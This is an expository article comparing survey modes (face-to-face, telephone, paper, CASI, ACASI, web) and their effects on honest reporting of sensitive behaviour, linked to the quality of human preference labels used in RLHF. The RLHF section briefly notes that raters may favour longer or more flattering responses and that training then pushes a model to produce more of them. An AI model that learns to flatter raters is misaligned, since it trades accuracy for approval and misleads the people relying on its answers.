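# Computer-Assisted Self-Interviewing and the Honesty of Human Feedback for AI

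## Survey modes and human feedback

Computer-assisted self-interviewing (CASI) is a survey method in which people read questions on a computer and enter the answers themselves, so that no interviewer hears them. Researchers use it mostly for questions about drugs, sex and other things people hesitate to tell a stranger, because respondents often admit more to a computer than to a person. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models in which people compare a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards the kind of output they chose. Both methods use answers that people give in a particular setting as data.

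### One question in seven survey modes

Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, call a question sensitive if a truthful answer might bring disapproval or other consequences, such as legal ones, or if people see the question itself as an invasion of privacy. Questions about drug use clearly fit this definition. For example, the *Marijuana-Use* list in Add Health, a long-running US study of adolescents, includes the item "In the past year, have you used marijuana?"

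A survey mode is the method used to ask a respondent a question and collect the answer. The marijuana question can be worded the same way in every mode below, but the modes differ in who could learn the answer.

| Survey mode | How the question arrives | How the answer goes back | Who can learn it on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | An interviewer reads it aloud | Speech | The interviewer and anyone in earshot |
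| Telephone interview | An interviewer reads it over the line | Speech | The interviewer and anyone near the respondent |
| Automated telephone | A recorded voice reads it | Keys on the phone | Nobody, unless someone watches the keys and knows the question |
| Paper form | Print | A mark on the page | Anyone who sees the page, including whoever collects it |
| CASI | Text on a computer screen | Keyboard or touch | Anyone who can see the screen |
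| ACASI (audio-CASI) | A recorded voice in headphones, usually with text on screen | Keyboard or touch | Anyone who can see the screen |
| Web | Text on the respondent's own device | Keyboard or touch | Anyone who can see the screen; no interviewer is there |

In a face-to-face interview, the respondent has to tell a stranger the answer, often in the respondent's own home. The interviewer learns the answer whether they record it on paper or on a laptop. (Survey researchers call the laptop version computer-assisted personal interviewing, or CAPI, which is easy to confuse with CASI.) In a telephone interview, the respondent can't see the interviewer, but the interviewer still hears the answer. A parent in the same room hears it too, and may well guess the question.

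An automated telephone interview usually begins with a person. In the survey behind *Epidemiology of Undiagnosed Trichomoniasis in a Probability Sample of Urban Young Adults*, staff at the University of Massachusetts in Boston called households, recruited a respondent and obtained consent. They then transferred the call to a computer for an average of 13 minutes. The respondent has therefore spoken to a person before the sensitive questions start, but that person is no longer on the line.

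Paper forms and the two kinds of CASI are all self-administered, meaning that respondents record their answers without telling them to an interviewer. Lessler and O'Reilly (1997), in *Mode of Interview and Reporting of Sensitive Issues*, point out that paper forms require respondents to read and to follow branching instructions such as "if no, skip to question 12." A computer does the branching automatically, and the headphones in ACASI remove most of the need to read. However, a paper form lets people look ahead and turn back, which they are less likely to do on a screen that shows one item at a time.

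Large surveys often combine modes in one interview. Britain's third National Survey of Sexual Attitudes and Lifestyles, which supplied the data for *Illicit drug use and its association with key sexual risk behaviours*, completed 15,162 interviews between 2010 and 2012. An interviewer asked about general health face to face, and the respondent then answered the questions on sex and illicit drugs by CASI. The main US drug survey, the National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH), is similar when conducted in person. SAMHSA, the US health agency that runs it, describes the procedure in a methods report, *2021 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH)* (2022). The interviewer reads out the first demographic questions and types in the replies. The respondent then uses the laptop and headphones to answer the drug questions, and the interviewer does not learn the answers. At the end, the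 interviewer asks about household income.

The web version has no interviewer to find a private place, so the script in SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH)* (2024) instructs respondents to be at home, somewhere private where nobody else can see their responses. It also has them create a secret four-digit PIN. The privacy requirement is slightly awkward for adolescents, who can't begin until they confirm that a parent or guardian is at home.

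This privacy is only from people nearby. The organisation running the survey receives the answer in every mode, and the respondent has to trust its promise about how it will handle that answer. SAMHSA stresses confidentiality to respondents, and its contractor collects no names with the interview data. But the contractor knows which address it wrote to, and a suspicious respondent may think of that.

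Tourangeau and Smith sort the in-person modes by three features: whether a computer is used, whether the respondent or an interviewer administers the questions, and whether the respondent hears or reads them. Keeping these features apart is important because a careless comparison changes two at once. If people report more drug use by CASI than in an ordinary interview, the cause might be the computer or the fact that no interviewer hears their answers. Tourangeau and Smith noted that several early studies of CASI had this flaw.

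### From hospital computers to AI interviewers

The first patient to take a medical interview from a computer did so at the University of Wisconsin in 1965, as Warner Slack recounts in *Cybermedicine* (1998). Slack, then a neurology resident, had written a set of questions about allergies for the LINC, a small laboratory computer, and an intern found him an older man who was recovering from a heart attack. The man laughed at some of the computer's comments and talked back to it, praising and criticising it in a way that Slack thought he would never have risked with a doctor.

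In the formal study that soon followed, *A Computer-Based Medical-History System*, Slack, Hicks and colleagues (1966) took allergy histories from 50 patients, who answered by pressing one of four keys. The computer's histories were better than the past histories physicians had recorded, but less detailed about current asthma. Slack had set out to save doctors' time and noticed patients' candour along the way. In *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, he recalls that some patients found it easier to communicate through the computer even when they were eager for their doctor to know their answers.

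Candour became a main reason for using computers once national surveys began to ask more intrusive questions. Tourangeau and Smith attribute these questions to concern about illicit drugs and then to the AIDS epidemic, which made people's sex lives a matter of public health. Laptops were still a novelty for interviewers in the mid-1980s but were common by the mid-1990s. In the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males, Turner, Ku and colleagues randomly assigned 1,690 respondents to ACASI or a paper form (*Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence*). The US household drug survey moved from paper to computer in 1999. In a telephone survey, Turner, Villarroel and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned adults to a human or an automated interviewer, and the automated interviews produced more reports of drug use (*Reducing bias in telephone survey estimates of the prevalence of drug use*).

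Web surveys were already common elsewhere when the COVID-19 pandemic pushed the US drug survey online in late 2020. In 2021, 38,120 people completed it on the web and 31,730 in person. SAMHSA's statisticians concluded that the new estimates were not comparable with those from 2020 or earlier, and the agency published the 2021 figures on their own. The change of mode had helped to break a series that went back decades, but it isn't certain how much of the break was a mode effect, meaning a difference in answers caused by the survey mode rather than by who was asked. People who will fill in a web form may differ from people who will open the door to an interviewer. The survey still offers both options, and SAMHSA (2026) based its latest national estimates on self-reports from more than 60,000 people.

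In the 2020s researchers began to use AI interviewers, which are language models that ask questions and follow-ups by text or voice. Slack's program could branch only among questions he had written beforehand, whereas a language model can respond to whatever the person has just said. Respondents are again telling things to something that replies, which restores some of the interaction that self-administration removed.

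### How RLHF turns choices into training

RLHF also starts by asking a person a question on a screen, in this case which of two pieces of text is better. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that the question takes this form because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. No one can write down a formula for what people want from a model, either. The usual procedure has four steps.

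1. The developer gives a language model a prompt and has it produce two outputs, A and B.
2. A rater reads both and records which is better. This record is a preference label. Many developers use a graded scale, such as five points with a tie in the middle; Anthropic's early work used eight points and no tie. For training, they normally reduce the grade to a plain win or loss.
3. The developer trains a second model, called the reward model, on a large set of these labels. It learns to give any output a score, with higher scores for outputs that raters would probably favour.
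4. The developer trains the original language model further. It produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

A label only compares one output with another. If both contain mistakes, the rater picks the less bad one, and the reward model still learns from that choice. Labels work best when the outputs come from the current family of models, so developers buy them in rounds. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, in which a vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks and the buyer expects to discard more of the early ones.

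Step 3 needs a rule that connects wins and losses to scores. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, treats as the backbone of reward modelling:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives to the two outputs, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If r(A) is 2.5 and r(B) is 1.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a rater will choose A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it.

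Training uses the formula in reverse, from known choices to unknown scores. The algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as it can. If the rater in the example picks B, which the reward model gave only a 27% chance, the adjustment narrows the gap between the scores or reverses it.

The formula includes only the choice and the two scores, not the rater's reasons. One person may choose A because it is accurate and another because it is longer or more flattering, but both labels push the scores in the same direction by the same amount. Any feature that regularly sways raters toward a response can therefore raise its score, and step 4 then trains the language model to produce more of that feature.

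### Where people still label in 2026

Developers now rely less on human labels for work that a computer can check. A program can check whether the solution to a math problem is correct, and a few lines of code can verify that a response followed an instruction to start every sentence with the letter g. Lambert's rule of thumb is that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder.

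Often a language model compares the two outputs in place of a human rater, which is called AI feedback. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model, since buying human labels is slow and expensive. Outsiders don't know the mix of human and AI feedback used to train the newest leading models. Professional workforces still produce preference data for the most popular ones, according to Lambert, and people also write prompts and work on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

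Ordinary users also supply labels when they choose between two chatbot replies or click a thumbs-up button. Some of these labels feed into training, and others serve only to compare models. Arena, a company that compares models by letting visitors to its public website vote between two models' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

It is difficult for outsiders to check the quality of this human feedback. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released its full human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Survey researchers can usually find the exact on-screen wording of the US government's questions about marijuana, but they can seldom find out what a rater at a leading AI company saw before choosing a response.

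Such details can substantially affect answers. Until 2023 the US drug survey asked about using inhalants "for kicks or to get high". The wording became "for fun or to get high" in 2024 and only "to get high" in 2025. SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* page explains that the last change affected answers enough for the agency to present inhalant use for 2025 alone. Lambert similarly notes that the number of points on a preference scale, and whether it allows a tie, change the data collected.

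Raters already answer on a screen, usually with no interviewer listening, as survey researchers recommend. But many of them are doing a paid job under detailed instructions, and the company that buys the labels can read every one. Their answers are also harder to check. A person either used marijuana in the past year or didn't, and a laboratory test can sometimes catch a false answer, but no test can show which of two poems a rater really preferred. Survey agencies and AI developers nevertheless both treat what people report as a measurement. Survey researchers have spent decades working out how such reports go wrong. Do the errors they found also appear in the feedback that trains AI?

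## Why people change their answers to sensitive questions

A respondent may give a false answer about marijuana because they misunderstood the question or forgot when they last smoked, rather than because they lied. To separate these causes, survey researchers usually divide answering into four steps. Roger Tourangeau described the steps in 1984 in a paper collected in *Background Papers*, by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues. His example was a question about whether the respondent has seen a doctor in the past two weeks.

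1. Comprehension: the respondent works out what the question means. Some people take "the past two weeks" to mean the last 14 days, others this calendar week plus the one before.
2. Retrieval: the respondent searches memory for the relevant facts. Two similar visits may have merged into one.
3. Judgment: the respondent turns those memories into an answer. Someone who remembers a visit but not its date has to estimate whether it counts, and emotionally important events tend to seem more recent than they were.
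4. Response: the respondent decides what to say. People leave things out to avoid embarrassment, and sometimes invent things to avoid disappointing the interviewer.

Deliberate editing happens at the response step, when the respondent has arrived at one answer but gives another. Yan (2016), in *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, treats it as an additional error to those from the other steps, so a person can misremember how often they used a drug and then report less than they remember.

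People don't always take the steps in order, and some refuse to answer before they have tried to remember anything. Mathiowetz, Brown and Bound, in *Measurement Error in Surveys of the Low-Income Population*, add an earlier step, encoding, when the event first enters memory. They suggest that a sensitive topic may affect encoding and retrieval as well as reporting, and note that survey researchers have done little to find out where answers become distorted.

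The four steps don't explain why people edit their answers. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) still found this approach useful but acknowledged that it had neglected motives and social pressures.

### What makes a question sensitive

*Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys* (Krumpal, 2011) gives three reasons why a question can be sensitive: the question is intrusive, disclosing the answer could do harm, or the true answer breaks a social norm. These reasons come from *Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007), a review of the research on misreporting.

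An intrusive question bothers people whatever their true answer is. Income is the usual example. In three rounds of the German General Social Survey between 1990 and 2006, 21% to 26% of respondents gave no figure for household income, while fewer than 1 in 200 withheld their age. Some people respond to an intrusive question by not returning the questionnaire at all. *Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census* describes a randomised trial in which a request for a Social Security number cut the mail response rate by 3.4 percentage points.

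The threat of disclosure depends on what the respondent has to hide. Someone who admits to stealing from an employer could be fired or prosecuted if the answer got out. The effect of social norms also depends on the respondent. A question about shoplifting is not sensitive for a person who has never shoplifted, because "no" is both true and respectable. Yan therefore separates questions that are sensitive to ask, which affect everyone, from questions that are sensitive to answer, which affect only some people.

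Norms vary a good deal in strength. Krumpal describes an online survey in which 2,075 Germans judged whether various acts were wrong and whether most people would feel uncomfortable admitting them. Shoplifting scored 79% on a combined measure of the two judgments, infidelity 73%, marijuana use 43% and riding without a ticket 22%.

The three reasons overlap. A teenager may hide marijuana use out of fear of the police, fear of a parent or embarrassment, and embarrassment is also a consequence of somebody finding out. The distinction is still useful because people who find a question intrusive mostly refuse to answer, while the other two reasons can lead people to answer falsely. A more private survey mode may do little for a respondent who thinks their income is nobody's business.

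### Lying, self-deception and forgetting

Some respondents knowingly give false answers to make a better impression on other people. Psychologists call this impression management and distinguish it from self-deception, in which people believe their own flattering answers. In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, Paulhus (1984) compared scores on several scales of socially desirable answering under anonymous and public conditions. Scores rose most in public on the scales most closely tied to impression management, which suggests that privacy reduces impression management more than self-deception.

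Forgetting is a separate problem. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) discuss it in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* in connection with voting. People often say they voted when they didn't. They may be lying to the interviewer, unable to admit even to themselves that they failed in a civic duty, or thinking of a different election. Removing the interviewer could stop the lying, but it probably won't help people admit the failure to themselves. It also can't stop them from confusing one election with another, though better question wording sometimes can.

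The answer alone doesn't show which of these happened, so some researchers also time it. Deliberate editing should take longer, because the respondent has to weigh the truth against a safer answer. Andersen and Mayerl (2019), in *Responding to Socially Desirable and Undesirable Topics*, timed trainee teachers in Germany who used CASI on a tablet to assess their own suitability for the job. The trainees gave flattering answers faster when the trait was desirable and more slowly when it was undesirable. People seem to claim virtues without much thought and to hesitate before denying a fault. *Rushing towards virtue* supports the first half of this interpretation with an experiment that randomly assigned 1,500 Americans to answer a social desirability scale quickly or slowly. Those who had to hurry gave more socially desirable answers.

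So some of the bias is automatic. But Andersen and Mayerl warn that their findings may not apply to illegal behaviour or infidelity. A question about cocaine use is much riskier to answer than one about whether you are a naturally funny teacher. On sensitive topics in general, Tourangeau and Yan concluded that misreporting is largely situational and more or less motivated. It depends on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report and on how the survey is designed.

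### The social reference theory

Blair and colleagues use "sensitivity bias" as the general term because "social desirability bias" leaves open whose desires matter, and because it doesn't fit a respondent who is afraid of prison. According to their social reference theory, sensitivity bias occurs for a given respondent if and only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The respondent has a social referent in mind, meaning a person or organisation whose reaction matters to them.
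2. The respondent believes that the referent can learn the answer, at least approximately.
3. The respondent believes that the referent prefers a particular answer (or no answer).
4. The respondent expects a cost from giving a different one, such as embarrassment, a fine or violence.

Each condition concerns what the respondent believes, which may be wrong. A survey agency can keep its data perfectly secure and still get false answers from people who doubt that the data is safe. Respondents to the Afrobarometer, a series of African opinion surveys, disagree widely about who sponsors it, so people asked the same question may have quite different referents in mind.

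If any condition fails, the bias should disappear. Selling one's vote is illegal in the Philippines, for instance, yet direct questions about it seem to produce little bias there. One researcher whom Blair and colleagues cite suggests that this may be because the authorities rarely enforce the law, which would remove much of the expected cost. (It may also be because vote buying is so common.)

Krumpal's review describes a more direct test of the idea that people weigh risks and harms. Rasinski and colleagues gave 96 men and 96 women written scenarios about someone answering survey questions on drunk driving and either abortion or past sex partners. The researchers varied whether an interviewer asked the questions, whether the interviewer was 20 or 50 years old, and whether family members were present. Participants expected less honesty with an older interviewer or with family present. Their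 ratings also tracked how likely they thought a bad outcome was, multiplied by how bad it would be. However, participants were guessing about an imaginary respondent, and people may not know what they would do themselves.

Blair and colleagues expect different referents to matter in a household interview than in a telephone or online survey.

| Survey mode | 1. Likely referents | 2. Can they learn the answer? | 3. Clues to the preferred answer | 4. Cost of a different answer |
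|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Interviewer, family in earshot | Yes | Interviewer's age, looks and manner | Disapproval on the spot, trouble at home |
| Telephone interview | Interviewer, family nearby | Interviewer yes; family if they guess the question | Interviewer's voice | Disapproval, but no face to watch |
| Automated telephone | Family nearby | Hardly | No live interviewer | No disapproval during the call |
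| Paper form | Whoever collects or sees the form | Yes, unless the respondent can seal it in an envelope | Interviewer's looks, if one is present | Small if nobody reads it on the spot |
| CASI and ACASI | Interviewer in the room, family | Only if they see the screen | Interviewer's looks and manner | Small from the interviewer, unchanged from family |
| Web | Family | Only if they see the screen | No interviewer | Unchanged from family |

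Self-administration mainly changes the second condition. With CASI, respondents may still care what the interviewer in the room thinks, but they don't have to tell the interviewer their answers. Respondents who fear the organisation running the survey have little reason to be more honest with its computer. Promises of confidentiality help slightly on sensitive questions, according to Krumpal. In three experiments on non-sensitive topics, elaborate promises led more people to refuse than short promises or none, perhaps because they made people wonder what there was to worry about.

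A spouse who overhears an interview but already knows the truth learns nothing from an honest answer, and may even make lying awkward. Krumpal reports a meta-analysis of nine surveys in which a parent's presence clearly made answers more socially acceptable, while a spouse's presence had no significant effect. None of these surveys assigned bystanders at random, so families who stay nearby during the interview may differ from those who don't. Teenagers also report more drug use at school than at home, possibly because they understate it near their parents and exaggerate it near their friends. If so, moving the survey changes both who might see the answer and which answer that person would prefer.

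Bias can persist in private, which is an objection to any theory of this kind. In an earlier account by the sociologist Volker Stocké, bias is the product of three factors: the desire for approval, a lack of privacy, and a clear belief about which answer others would like. If any factor is zero, there is no bias. Andersen and Mayerl reject the idea that bias requires a lack of privacy, citing many studies in which anonymity made little or no difference. Blair and colleagues can accommodate these results because they allow respondents to be their own referents, and respondents know their own answers in any survey mode. But this makes the theory harder to refute, since one can explain any bias that remains under full privacy by saying that the respondent was protecting their self-image.

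### Measuring the bias

For a yes-or-no question, Blair and colleagues define sensitivity bias as

δ = π − π*

where π is the share of respondents who report the behaviour and π* is the share who have actually done it. A negative δ means underreporting, and a positive δ means overreporting.

Suppose that 20% of a population used marijuana in the past year and that 30% of those users deny it to an interviewer. If no non-user claims to have used it, the survey estimate is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, or 14%, and δ is −6 percentage points. If a more private mode cuts the denial rate to 10%, the estimate is 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, or 18%, and δ is −2 points. Reported use is then higher by a factor of 18/14, or about 1.3, even though actual use is the same.

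That factor depends only on the two denial rates. With a true prevalence of 2%, the same change in honesty would raise the reported figure from 1.4% to 1.8%, again a factor of about 1.3 but a gain of only 0.4 points. A mode effect that looks large as a ratio can therefore be small in percentage points. Researchers who see only the 14% and the 18% also can't work out the true prevalence. They would get the same two results if the true prevalence were 18%, with 22% of users denying it in the first mode and none in the second.

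When people like to claim a behaviour, such as voting, the false claims come from those who haven't done it. In the first US National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 63%. If false claims explained the whole 11-point gap, about 30% of non-voters (11 out of 37) must have made one. Some of the gap probably has other causes, such as non-voters declining to take part. Blair and colleagues used indirect questions that hide each person's answer in a count, and found that sensitivity biases were typically smaller than 10 points across many topics.

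Krumpal models an individual's answer as the true score, plus a bias (δ), plus random error. Random errors tend to cancel out when researchers average many answers, but a larger sample doesn't reduce a bias that pushes everyone in the same direction.

Biases can also push in opposite directions. Women tend to understate how many sex partners they have had, and men tend to overstate it. Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, give a political example: a Democrat may be reluctant to admit believing that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, and a Republican may be reluctant to admit not believing it. If half of a sample understates a belief by 10 points and the other half overstates it by 10, δ is zero for the whole sample even though both groups misreport. Hatz and Randahl studied the consequences by simulation and acknowledge that existing surveys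 have not firmly established such opposite biases.

All of this arithmetic compares answers with a true value, π*. Blair and colleagues assume that each person has exactly one true answer and understands that the researcher is asking for it. That is reasonable for marijuana use in the past year but less so for opinions. Someone who has never considered whether a chatbot should tell users when it disagrees with them may still pick an answer, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Someone else may sincerely hold two conflicting views. Neither person has a single true answer to hide, so if they answer differently on a computer than to an interviewer, researchers can't assume they are being more honest.

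## How answers differ between a human interviewer, a paper form and a computer

Tourangeau and Smith distinguish three features, which researchers can test separately by comparing an interviewer with self-administration, a paper form with a computer, and a silent computer with one that reads the questions aloud. On average, removing the interviewer makes the largest difference, replacing paper with a computer makes a smaller one, and adding sound may make none.

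### Telling an interviewer or answering privately

In their 1996 experiment, Tourangeau and Smith avoided the flaw they had noticed in earlier studies by using a laptop in every condition. They surveyed more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois, each by CASI, ACASI, or an interviewer who read the questions and typed in the replies. More people admitted to using illegal drugs when they entered the answers themselves, especially with ACASI. Since everyone's answers went into a computer, the computer alone can't explain the difference.

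Self-administration also narrowed the gap between the numbers of sex partners that men and women reported. Such a gap suggests misreporting, because in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, every heterosexual partnership adds one to each side's total, so the averages should match. If men exaggerate to an interviewer and women understate, privacy should lower men's figures and raise women's, so a more private mode doesn't always increase reporting.

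People mostly feel pressure to underreport illegal drug use. Tourangeau and Yan (2007) compared self-administered questions with interviewer-administered ones across seven studies and found that self-administration raised reported drug use by a median factor of 1.3.

Results from poorer countries vary much more. Phillips, Gomez and colleagues (2010), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of quantitative interviewing tools*, pooled 15 data sets on HIV risk from low- and middle-income countries. Each compared face-to-face interviews with a more private method, usually ACASI. Reports of forced sex were fairly consistently more common with the private method, with an odds ratio of 1.47 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.94). The odds are the share who say yes divided by the share who say no. If 10% reported forced sex to an interviewer, an odds ratio of 1.47 would mean about 14% with the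 private method.

For the other three outcomes, the studies disagreed so much that the average is a poor guide to any single study. Phillips and colleagues measured this with I², the share of the variation between studies that is not due to chance. It was 93% for ever having had sex, 89% for sex without a condom and 75% for number of partners. The private methods brought more reports in Asia, in cities, in studies where more than 60% of respondents had secondary education, and when the question covered a shorter period.

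The social reference theory would predict some of this variation. Saying that she has had sex may be dangerous for an unmarried girl of 16, while a married woman of 30 has no reason to hide it and a boy of 16 may want to claim it. A study that mixes such people can easily produce a small average effect, or one in an unexpected direction.

Researchers also ran the studies differently. Phoo (2022), in *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes*, reviewed 21 papers from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and judged them too varied to pool. Of 14 comparisons on having multiple sexual partners, ACASI brought more reports than face-to-face interviews in 10, about as many in two and fewer in two. But the studies variously defined "multiple partners" as more than one partner, casual partners or group sex, over periods ranging from the past month to a lifetime. In half of the studies, the same people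 answered in more than one mode, so they may have remembered their earlier answers. The effect was sometimes very large, as in a South African study of 849 women, where the odds of reporting more than one partner were 6.4 times as high with ACASI.

### Opinions about other people and about work

Most of these experiments asked people about their behavior. Raters of AI outputs mostly report opinions, so experiments on opinions are more relevant to human feedback, but they are harder to interpret.

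Stark, van Maaren and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Social Desirability Pressures on Whites’ Endorsement of Racial Stereotypes*, used a large 2008 US election survey in which 1,009 white Americans rated how hardworking and how intelligent they thought members of various racial groups were. They answered by ACASI before the presidential election and aloud to an interviewer afterwards. By ACASI, 49% rated whites as more hardworking than Black people, compared with 45% aloud, and 44% rated whites as more intelligent, compared with 40% aloud.

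That looks like prejudice that people hid from the interviewer, but the share who rated whites as *less* hardworking than Black people also rose, from 3% when answering aloud to 8% by ACASI. On the computer, respondents gave both groups lower marks for hard work on average. Perhaps they were ruder in general when no one was listening, or less careful.

The timing also weakens the comparison. Everyone used ACASI first, and the country elected its first Black president between the two interviews. To check whether the election itself might have changed people's answers, Stark and colleagues used a separate online panel of 12,871 white Americans, who answered similar questions privately before and after it. The share who rated whites as more hardworking fell by 3.4 percentage points, and the share who rated them as more intelligent fell by 1.8 points. The two surveys used different rating scales,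 so one can't simply subtract these figures from the gaps of about 4 points in the main survey. Still, a good part of the apparent mode effect may have been a real change of opinion.

Stark and colleagues also checked whether the spoken or the computer answers better predicted related attitudes. The spoken answers did at least as well, and sometimes clearly better. For example, they were more strongly associated with how people felt about the idea of a Black president, and with results on a test of automatic reactions to Black and white faces. If the computer had brought out people's real views, the computer answers should have been the better predictors. The researchers suggest that professional interviewers may earn enough trust to get honest answers, or that people answer less carefully when they feel unobserved.

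Interviewers can influence answers about race. Stark and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in Detroit that randomly assigned white respondents to a Black or a white interviewer and asked whether they would mind a relative marrying a Black person. With a Black interviewer, 72% said they would not mind, compared with 26% with a white interviewer. It's unclear who was being honest. Some people may have been polite to the Black interviewer, and some may have told the white interviewer what they thought other white people in Detroit wanted to hear. The difference between answers given to an interviewer and answers given to a computer must therefore depend on who the interviewer is.

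A more recent example concerns job satisfaction. Researchers have interviewed British workers face to face for the Skills and Employment Survey since 1986, and in 2024 they also ran a web version. O'Connor (2026), in *هل يبوح الناس للذكاء الاصطناعي بما لا يقولونه للبشر؟*, the Arabic edition of a Financial Times column on AI interviewers, reports that 14% of workers interviewed face to face in 2024 were dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23% of those surveyed online. The face-to-face figure in 2012 was 17%, so dissatisfaction fell by 3 percentage points if both years' figures come from interviews, but rose by 6 if the 2012 interviews are compared with the 2024 web survey.

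Francis Green, one of the academics behind the survey, attributes such gaps to social desirability bias. That is only safe if the two samples were comparable, and they did not come from a random split of one group. Butt, Jessop and colleagues (2025), in *Skills and Employment Survey 2024*, the survey team's report on the change of mode, set out the differences:

| | Face to face | Web |
|---|---|---|
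| Where the people came from | Random addresses that interviewers visited | A standing panel of people who had answered an earlier survey and agreed to do more |
| Completed interviews in Great Britain | 2,824 | 1,892 |
| Response | 32% of eligible people found | 64% of those invited to the first part, but about 5% counting from the panel's original recruitment |
| Fieldwork | September 2023 to July 2024 | September to December 2023 |
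| Format | One interview | Two shorter questionnaires a few weeks apart |

About 100 people in the web sample actually answered by telephone, which is too few to affect the results much.

Before weighting, the panel resembled the working population rather better than the face-to-face sample did, even though the panel's response rate was only 5%. Men in their twenties, for instance, make up 9.9% of workers but were only 6.1% of the people interviewed face to face. Butt and colleagues then weighted both samples to match official figures for age, sex, occupation, region, education and ethnicity. The weighted samples were also similar in marital status, children, health and most job characteristics, which the weights didn't target.

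Across 312 questions, 75% showed a sizeable and statistically significant difference between the modes on at least one answer option. When the researchers controlled for people's personal and job characteristics, 74% still did, so observable differences between the samples can't explain much. The researchers had also predicted in advance that people would give an interviewer a more positive or respectable answer on 167 questions. The difference went in the predicted direction on 135 of them, or 81%, and was statistically significant on 105.

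This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence of a mode effect. People who join a panel and keep answering its questionnaires might be gloomier about work in ways nobody measured, which would produce the same pattern. The typical panel member had also completed three earlier rounds of questions, and that experience may have affected their answers.

A technical report of the same title by Butt, Moss and colleagues (2025) explains that even the face-to-face respondents were meant to answer two sections by CASI on the interviewer's laptop, including the one on well-being at work. About 83% did so, and the others answered at least one section through the interviewer. Differences between the samples were generally smaller in these sections, as expected if self-administration matters, but 84 of the 107 questions that the researchers considered at risk still differed after the controls. Either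 having an interviewer in the room affects people even when they type their answers privately, or the people in the samples differ. If the question on job satisfaction was in the well-being section, most of the people behind the 14% figure never told an interviewer their answer, so the gap needs some explanation other than reluctance to complain aloud.

The nine-point gap therefore probably reflects both a mode effect and an unknown difference between the two groups of people. A survey that randomly assigned people to the two modes could separate these two causes.

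### Paper forms and computers

A paper form already spares respondents from saying anything aloud. Does a computer do better than that?

Turner, Ku and colleagues compared audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI) with paper forms in a 1995 experiment with 1,690 adolescent males. Reports of sex with another male, of injecting drugs and of sex with someone who injected drugs were all at least three times as common with ACASI as on paper. The control group answered on paper and not to an interviewer, so the experiment does not show that boys disclose more to a computer than to a person, though it is easy to misremember it that way. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) lists the experiment at one point among comparisons with interviewers, although its analysis correctly treats it as a comparison between paper and computer.

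The correct reading makes the result more surprising, since both groups had some privacy. One possible reason for the difference is that pencil marks stay visible on the page, while an answer on a screen goes away when the next question appears. Weisband and Kiesler (1996) wrote that answers seem to "disappear" into the computer. But the ACASI system that Turner and colleagues used also read the questions aloud and took each boy to the right next question, so some of the difference may come from boys who struggled with the paper form.

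The behaviours were also rare, which makes large ratios easier to get. In a group of 845 (half the sample), 1% is about eight people, so a few more admissions can double or triple the figure. Turner and colleagues found increases for several other risk behaviours too, but the factors of three or more they reported were for these rare and heavily stigmatised ones.

Gnambs and Kaspar's meta-analysis gives a better idea of the usual effect. They collected experiments in which people answered questions about drugs, sex, delinquency or victimisation on paper or on a computer, without an interviewer asking the questions. They included only anonymous surveys, in studies that assigned people to paper or computer at random or had the same people use both. This left 48 samples with 125,672 people and 460 comparisons. One sample of 80,515 people would have outweighed the rest, so they capped the weight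 of the largest samples.

For each comparison they calculated

ratio = p(computer) / p(paper)

where each p is the share of people who reported the behaviour in that mode. They call the result an odds ratio, but it is a ratio of proportions, which is simpler to interpret. The pooled value was 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 1.3. If 10% report something on paper, about 12% would report it on a computer. The label makes little difference for rare behaviours but a good deal for common ones. Starting from 50% on paper, a ratio of 1.19 gives 59.5% on a computer, while a true odds ratio of 1.19 would give only 54%.

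The effect varied by subject:

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Ratio, computer to paper | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour | 51 | 1.29 | 1.12 to 1.51 |
| Alcohol, tobacco and drugs | 300 | 1.17 | 1.07 to 1.26 |
| Delinquency | 53 | 1.14 | 0.98 to 1.35 |
| Abuse or attempted suicide | 56 | 1.07 | 0.96 to 1.20 |

The last two intervals include 1, so these data are compatible with no effect for delinquency or victimisation. The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is also uncertain.

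Gnambs and Kaspar also asked whether the computer helps more when a question is more sensitive. They measured a question's sensitivity by dividing the number of students in a large US school survey who skipped it by the number who answered yes. For every 100 students who said they had used heroin, about 63 others skipped the question. For marijuana, the figure was 6. The computer's advantage was larger for more sensitive behaviours, with a predicted ratio of 1.63, compared with 1.43 for less sensitive ones.

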